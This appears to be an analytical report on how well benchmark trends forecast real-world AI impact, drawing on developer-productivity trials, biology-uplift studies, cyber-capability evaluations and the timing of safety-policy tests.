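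The table shows what the forecasts and the result would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2 to 39%. The slowdown could have been slight, but a speed-up as large as forecast is very unlikely. Even after doing the work, the developers believed AI had saved them time, so surveys that ask people how much AI helps them are weak evidence.

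Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew better.

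The result does not contradict METR's time-horizon trend, because that trend is based mostly on how long tasks take newcomers, and a system that can match a newcomer may still slow down an expert. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help much more.

### Why the second trial was hard to interpret

METR began another trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026), based on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took only 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

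METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some would not join a study that required them to do so for half their tasks. Between 30 and 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks from the study for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only two with it.

Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The overall saving is 21.5%. If the developer withholds those 30 from the trial, the measured saving is 5%, because randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks included.

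METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to report how long each task took. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than the measured one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum reanalysis, raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to about 20% by filling in the missing tasks and developers. But it deliberately uses values that favour a large speed-up, so 20% is not a best guess.

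At face value, the ten returning developers went from taking 1.19 times as long with AI to taking 0.82 times as long, an improvement by a factor of about 1.45. In the same period, the time horizon grew roughly fivefold, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than five for Claude Opus 4.5. Longer horizons may well have made these developers faster, but clearly not in proportion. Two trials with overlapping intervals can't establish the relation a forecaster would need to convert time horizons into speedups.

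### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The results of a trial of people using AI depend on both the quality of the AI's work and how people use it. A study published in March, METR (2026), assessed only the work. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The five models that wrote them ranged from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

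Reviewers disagree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved scored 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when automatic tests did. Some rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the problem or broke existing code. METR notes that leading models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own at the time of the first developer trial. The gap between tests and maintainers makes the slowdown in that trial a little less surprising.

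The size of the gap is well established for these models and projects, but whether it is growing or shrinking is not. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, maintainers' approval rose faster than the test scores.

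The study may also exaggerate the gap for an agent that works with a person. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. OpenAI notes that the tests can be too strict, but METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution in only one of the 27 problems they checked for this.

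### More code, and somewhat more software

Field studies can follow thousands of people in their ordinary work, but they can't assign AI at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the project has accepted. The study uses records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

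By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 a month to 44, a factor of 2.09. The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Reversals of earlier changes did not rise as a share of the total.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers whose use had not changed in the same month, and found an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest came in early 2026 for all developers at once, perhaps because of AI tools that everyone used or for other reasons. At this company, which did not limit spending on AI tools, the effect of AI therefore lies between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The gain was 44% in newer code but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in code from before 2022. The smaller gain in older code is consistent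 with the slowdown Becker and colleagues found in old, complex projects.

Reviewing became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and people left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The steady rate of reversals is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't reflect defects that nobody has noticed yet.

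In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further towards the finished product. They matched each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the effect of adopting three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
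|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Code commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need more time to find them.

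Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines what AI helped to make with human effort. A simplified version with one stage is

Y = (a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is finished output, X is the amount of code, H is human work such as reviewing, and a is the weight on code. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily code can substitute for human work. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose both weights are one half and both inputs start at 1. If code grows 2.8-fold and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If code grew 2.8-fold and people could also review and release twice as much, output would be 2.3 times as high.

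A forecast based on a benchmark that measures only coding would therefore predict growth in output that doesn't happen until AI also speeds up the later stages. Output could then rise quickly without any change in the coding trend. The exact figures are uncertain because the study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and because developers chose when to adopt AI.

The same problem affects estimates of research speed. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa considered Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Even on that optimistic account, the eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in research.

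### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

Discoveries are closer to what many forecasts are ultimately about. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected public records of discoveries and looked for a steeper slope from about January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in security. The table counts publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The last column scales the 2026 figures to a full year.

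| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

In the records, AI is credited with nearly half of the 2026 findings in cURL and OpenSSL, but only 11% in Firefox and about 1% at Microsoft. Some of the rise could also be because people spent more on searching, partly out of fear of what AI would find. According to the security firm VulnCheck, disclosures grew 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit grew only 10%. Attacks often follow disclosure by months or years, so that delay could explain the difference.

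METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but the acceleration was hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, which METR called weak evidence. That judgement is now out of date, since OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September.

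METR found no clear acceleration in seven public records of algorithmic progress. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year from software improvements since 2013, with no recent change in pace. AI contributed five records to a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, but these account for a fairly small share of its total progress. METR finds this puzzling, because researchers reported in January that a simple AI method had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried.

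Secrecy is one possible reason. A company that finds a faster way to train models has an incentive to keep it private, whereas people who find software flaws usually want them fixed and disclosed. Public records therefore can't rule out faster algorithmic progress inside companies, and METR's later work at Anthropic suggests it may be happening.

### Tasks that require judgement

According to Newsroom America, the tasks in METR's November 2026 update that require judgement are relevant to automating AI research. Models did not design any evaluations that METR staff found useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards such tasks and was not surprised by the results.

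A researcher who chooses the wrong experiment gains little from an agent that can run it perfectly. These results therefore count against forecasts that use success on checkable tasks to predict when AI will replace researchers. They provide less evidence about how fast judgement is improving, because a small test can produce no successes even when the true success rate is well above zero. If models submitted 30 designs and each had a 10% chance of being useful, all 30 would fail about 4% of the time.

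### A discount, a delay or a slower trend

A forecaster can adjust a benchmark forecast for these gaps by assuming that performance on real work stays at a fixed fraction of the benchmark result, reaches the same level later, or improves more slowly. Suppose a model's 50% time horizon is eight hours on benchmark tasks and two hours on real work, and the benchmark horizon doubles every six months.

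| Relation to the test horizon | Real work in one year | In two years | In two years, if the test horizon stays at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount: always a quarter as long | 8 hours | 32 hours | 2 hours |
| Delay: the same length a year later | 8 hours | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| Slower trend: doubles half as often | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |

A discount and a delay give the same forecast only while the test horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. If test scores stopped rising, a delay would let real work catch up, for example as companies learned to use the models they already had. Under a discount, the gap would remain. A slower trend gives a different forecast from the start, and after two years its horizon is a quarter as long as in the other two forecasts.

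The merge study is consistent with a discount, but it can't rule out a slower trend. The company that He and colleagues studied provides some evidence for a delay. It took ten months to double its output, and its developers produced more as they used AI more. But time since adoption explains little of the increase by itself. Developers' output was 1.32 times its pre-adoption level after three months, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

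A slower trend fits finished software better. In Demirer and colleagues' study, automatic completion raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. At the same ratio, the later 180% gain in commits would have raised releases by 50%, but they rose by only 30%. Part of that shortfall could be a delay, because a release takes longer to prepare than a commit.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a widening gap inside AI companies too. Naam used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate models' 80% horizons on METR's tasks, then compared these estimates with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If test horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals a delay of about 18 months. A constant discount or delay would keep this factor the same, but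 Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the estimates from June to October. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it covers only four months and part of the gap could come from converting index scores into horizons.

Overall, the evidence favours a slower trend, with a further discount, for work that people have to review, release or judge. It does not support applying that slower trend to all work. For example, disclosures of security flaws sped up sharply in 2026, and a program can often confirm that such a flaw is real. A forecaster should therefore ask how much of the job a computer can check and which steps still depend on people.

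Repeating the merge study with models released a year later could show whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is growing. If maintainers' scores rise 9.6 points a year more slowly, the gap would grow from 24 points to about 34. With a standard error of 2.7 points in each study, that change would be about 2.5 times its own standard error, enough to distinguish a growing gap from a constant one. The new study would need fresh problems, because SWE-bench Verified is no longer a reliable measure, and METR would have to run the older models on them too.

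## Forecasts and tests of dangerous abilities in biology and hacking

Researchers can check a forecast about programming by watching programmers work, but they can't check a forecast about biological attacks or crippling cyberattacks that way because the test would cause the harm. Instead, they measure a stand-in, such as a written exam on laboratory problems, a trial in which beginners carry out harmless procedures, or an attack on a simulated network. Someone then has to judge how closely the stand-in resembles a real attack, because no safe experiment can determine that.

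Errors in timing also have unequal costs. If a developer finishes a safeguard six months before a dangerous ability arrives, it has spent money early and perhaps delayed a product. If it finishes six months late, people can use the ability without the safeguard. Suppose each month early costs E and each month late costs L. Putting the safeguard off by another month saves E if the ability has not yet arrived and costs L if it has. The two balance at the date when

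P(the ability has arrived) = E / (E + L)

If being ready a month late is as bad as being ready a month early, the developer should aim for the median forecast date. If it is nine times as bad, the developer should be ready by the date at which the ability has only a 10% chance of having arrived. Forecasters should make the forecast as accurate as possible and leave this caution to the planners who choose the date. If both shift the date earlier to be safe, they count the same caution twice.

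### When AI would match the best virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by the research organisations SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants predicted that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a group of top virologists in April 2025, so most forecasts were more than four and a half years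 too late. o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of individual experts on questions in their own fields.

Most experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but the institute thinks a second one, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats, had probably already arrived.

The forecasters seem to have misjudged how capable models already were more than how fast they would improve. A model reached the level within months of the survey, so the best models were probably already close when people answered. Forecasters had no current score, so they had to guess both the starting point and the rate of progress. Testing one of the best models first and printing its score next to the question would have shown them how little improvement was still needed.

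The date mattered because the experts thought the risk of an epidemic would rise once AI matched the top virology team. Their median estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached that level. Taken literally, the o3 result should have raised the estimate fivefold. But when the institute later surveyed a different group, the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

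The second group may not have known about the o3 result, or may have thought less of the test. The difference also has a statistical explanation. Someone who expects a match after 2030 would conclude from a match by early 2026 that AI in general was advancing much faster than they had thought. Part of the jump to 1.5% may reflect that surprise rather than the risk that a high score on this one test would add.

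### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. All the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

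For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

| Estimate | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
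| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Measured | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The median forecast for the AI group, 27%, was clearly too high. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 people in the trial would have finished, but only four did.

The trial is much weaker evidence about whether AI helps. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts of 12% and 27% imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval. The forecasters were wrong about how many people would succeed, but they could still have been roughly right about how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances. Too few people finished for the trial to tell. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

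Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is less reliable than the planned one because they chose it after the trial. They also split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. These 21 results are not independent, since the same people went through the steps in order. But partial progress is a useful measure when complete success is rare, just as OpenAI learned more from small models' pass rates than it would have from single attempts.

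The planners chose the number of participants based on their estimate of the share of beginners who would succeed without AI. That estimate was almost three times the actual share. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or more time in future trials.

### How a test score and a trial can point in different directions

A model can answer questions correctly without making the person who asks much better at the job. Suppose a job requires both a correct plan and the manual skill to carry it out. AI raises a beginner's chance of getting the plan right from 60% to 90%, but only one beginner in ten has the skill. A test of planning would show a gain of 30 percentage points, but the share of people who finish the job would rise only from 6% to 9%. In a group of 77, that is about two more people, too few for a trial of this size to distinguish from luck.

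The two kinds of measurement also test different things. On the VCT, the model works alone on questions that experts worded precisely. In the trial, a beginner had to decide what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong, and act on it. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows a technique better than text.

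A third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Beginners can therefore get a lot of help from AI when the task only requires an answer on a screen. This makes it less likely that clumsy prompting explains the whole laboratory result, and more likely that the physical work mattered, although the two studies used different tasks.

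The best result for a forecaster to rely on depends on who might misuse the model. For someone with no training, the laboratory trial is closer to the real situation. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and can spot a bad answer. The trial also covers only models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

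Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after the trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because the trial could not rule out a doubling of success.

Their new forecasts may rise too slowly. The median forecast for the AI group in a repeat of the trial was a 7% success rate with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Forecasters had assumed similarly slow progress on the VCT, and their forecasts were wrong by years. Manual skill could well improve more slowly than test scores, but one trial cannot establish how much more slowly. A repeat of the same size could not test the 7% forecast either, because 7% would mean five successes, only one more than in the first trial. It could easily detect a success rate of 25%, or about 19 people. If such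 a trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

Within the same field, forecasters expected AI to reach a test score years later than it did, and expected five times as much success in the laboratory as was measured. Moving every forecast date earlier would have corrected the first error but made the second worse.

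### How fast hacking ability has grown

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Like METR, it compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, but it uses an 80% success rate. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

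AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. The November 2025 estimate was eight months, and the February 2026 estimate, based on models since late 2024, was 4.7 months. The horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

Outside estimates are in the same range. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 analysis that found a doubling time of about five months, when the best models' 50% horizon was six minutes. A later study by Lyptus Research, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, so the choice of starting date alone changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

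Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did far better than either of AISI's trends implied. A trend line through Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have reached about 28 minutes by early April if it doubled every eight months, or 40 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more every time it tried, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

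AISI had checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single past model therefore determined the trend, but AISI could not have learned from this check that the next two models would exceed the trend.

AISI can't tell how far the two models exceeded the earlier trend. Estimating a time horizon requires tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the longest task in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours. AISI also limits every attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which is low, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so the limit probably hides part of the acceleration. AISI considers it unclear whether the two models represent a single break or a new, faster trend.

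### Calculating months ahead of a trend

Analysts often describe a jump like this by how many months ahead of trend a model is. They find the date at which the trend line reaches the model's score and subtract the model's release date. On an index that rises in a straight line, this is

months ahead = (measured score − trend score on the release date) / points gained per month

Suppose an index rises one point a month and its trend line is at 143 when a model scoring 150 is released. The model is seven points above the line, or seven months ahead. If the index rose two points a month, the same seven points would put it only three and a half months ahead.

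For a time horizon, the calculation uses doublings. Suppose the trend was at 30 minutes a year ago, and a new model has a horizon of four hours. That is eight times as long, or three doublings.

| Doubling time | Time the trend needs for three doublings | Time that has passed | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 12 months | 12 |
| 4.7 months | 14.1 months | 12 months | 2.1 |

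The same measurement therefore appears to be a year ahead of AISI's first trend and two months ahead of its second. A figure in months means little unless the analyst also names the trend line and the period used to fit it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by matching models directly, without a trend line. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Matching requires no assumption about the shape of progress, but it works only for a model that trails others. A record-breaking model has no earlier equal, so measuring its lead requires a trend line.

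### What Mythos Preview changed

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind Epoch's general index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a straight line fitted to models since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

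Epoch AI gives two reasons why some observers had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was in fact close to GPT-5.5, and many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. The gap became visible with the finished version and harder tests.

The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear, because no unsaturated benchmark measured this ability. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were taking part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave them access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits. If they had searched much more, they would have found more flaws even with an older model. The May count was 3.6 times the 2025 level, so if the amount of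 searching had tripled, each unit of effort would have found only 20% more flaws.

Results from cURL, a heavily checked project, are similar. Its maintainers had reportedly already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Its advantage may have been larger in less thoroughly searched code. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was probably mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. To measure any further advantage, researchers would have to give an older model the same budget and code.

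### From no successes to all of them

After Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, AISI spent five months preparing a harder one, called Zero Energy. The earlier network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a way in, whereas Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

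*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". He gave no date, so nobody can calculate how wrong that expectation was. The models ran with their safeguards off, so the results measure their abilities rather than what the public can do with them. Constantin also reports a misconfiguration in the testing, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

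If one model always fails a test and the next always succeeds, the test gives almost no information about how fast ability is improving. It shows that ability passed a certain level, but the newer model could be barely above that level or far beyond it. Even the success rate is uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which would happen about one time in 20 if its true success rate were 78%.

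Time and cost can still distinguish models after their success rates reach the maximum. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Tests are more informative when both models score somewhere in the middle. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security firm Irregular on work done with OpenAI, states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber set, while GPT-6 Astra solved 86. GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were about 3.5 times as high, but it still failed most of the challenges.

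### How far one jump should move a forecast

Suppose the old trend reaches a dangerous level in 24 months, and a new model is seven months ahead of that trend. The new forecast depends on what kind of jump the model made.

| Explanation | Months until the dangerous level | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| The result was an oddity and later models return to the trend | 24 | 20% |
| Ability jumped once and then grows at the old pace | 17 | 50% |
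| Ability jumped and now grows twice as fast | 8.5 | 30% |

With these probabilities the median is 17 months, so the central forecast moves by exactly the size of the jump. A forecaster who doubled the slope after one result would be treating a 30% possibility as certain. A developer for whom being ready a month late is nine times as bad as being ready a month early should prepare for the ability to arrive in 8.5 months, because the chance that it has arrived by then is well above 10%. One surprising model can therefore justify changing plans much more than the central forecast.

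Later results should change the probabilities. Mythos Preview's result was never very likely to be an oddity, since GPT-5.5, from another company, was also above the trend in the same month. Anthropic's next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5, arrived in June and was only modestly better. Epoch AI reports that it scored 36.7% on another test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. That looks more like a single jump than a faster pace. GPT-6 Astra's results in the autumn make a faster pace seem more likely again, although its large lead is over GPT-5.6 Sol, not the Mythos models.

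These results come from different tests, so they cannot settle whether ability jumped once or is now growing faster. Evaluators could learn more by running Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and both Astra models on one set of challenges that none of them fully solves, with the same token budget. Running that test before asking for new forecasts would also keep hacking experts from predicting a level that models have already reached, as the virologists did.

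## Safety rules that depend on a trend

Several AI developers have written safety policies around capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which further safeguards are required. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Such a policy depends on forecasts even if it never mentions them, because tests are scheduled on the assumption that ability won't grow too far between them, and because a developer has to start work on safeguards that take a long time to build before any test shows they are needed.

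### How far ability grows between tests

If an ability doubles every T months and tests are s months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^(s/T) from one test to the next. The table uses two of METR's estimates for time horizons.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

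At the faster pace, a developer has to test about every three months to keep the gap that six-month spacing gave before.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, an account of its models' dangers and safeguards, every three to six months. Each report's cutoff date can be up to 30 days before publication, so the latest report can be seven months out of date when the next one appears. In that time, horizons double at the slower pace and grow 3.8-fold at the faster one. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic may make that determination some time after the model gains the ability, so the rule works only if Anthropic tests its internal models often.

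A developer can instead tie the timing of tests to progress. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If it grows ninefold a year, it takes 7.6 months to quadruple, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute quadruples in 3.8 months, and tests become more frequent without a change to the policy.

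### How large the safety margin has to be

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep its existing safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. How far is enough depends on the growth before the next test, the time needed to build the safeguard, and the error in the measurement:

trigger level = D / (u · 2^((s + b)/T))

D is the dangerous level, b is the number of months needed to build the safeguard, and u is the factor by which the true ability could exceed the measured one. In this example, the dangerous level is a time horizon of 160 hours, tests are six months apart, and the safeguard takes three months to build. The value of u is 2.3, which is the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 divided by METR's estimate.

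| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Growth times measurement error | Start building at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 times | 5.6 times | 29 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.7 times | 13 times | 12 hours |
| 1.8 months | 32 times | 74 times | 2.2 hours |

The last row allows for a trend break that doubles the recent pace. GPT-5 had already reached the resulting trigger in August 2025, so protecting against trend breaks with a margin alone requires a low trigger. More frequent testing allows a higher one, and with monthly tests the trigger in the last row rises to 15 hours. A developer could run a quick automated test every month and follow it with a full assessment when the scores jump.

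More precise tests also raise the trigger. In the 3.6-month row, reducing u from 2.3 to 1.5 raises it from 12 hours to 19, as much as testing about two months sooner would. On a linear scale such as the ECI, the developer adds growth and measurement error instead of multiplying them. At 14 points a year, nine months of growth comes to 10.5 points.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

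One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the trend itself. It applies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research speeds up dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall capabilities at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

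Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Fitting two years of that progress into one means 81-fold growth. If training compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of growth at the normal rate.

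Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing power doesn't change, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest improvements are used up sooner when research is fast. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model is very simple and people judge their own speed-up badly.

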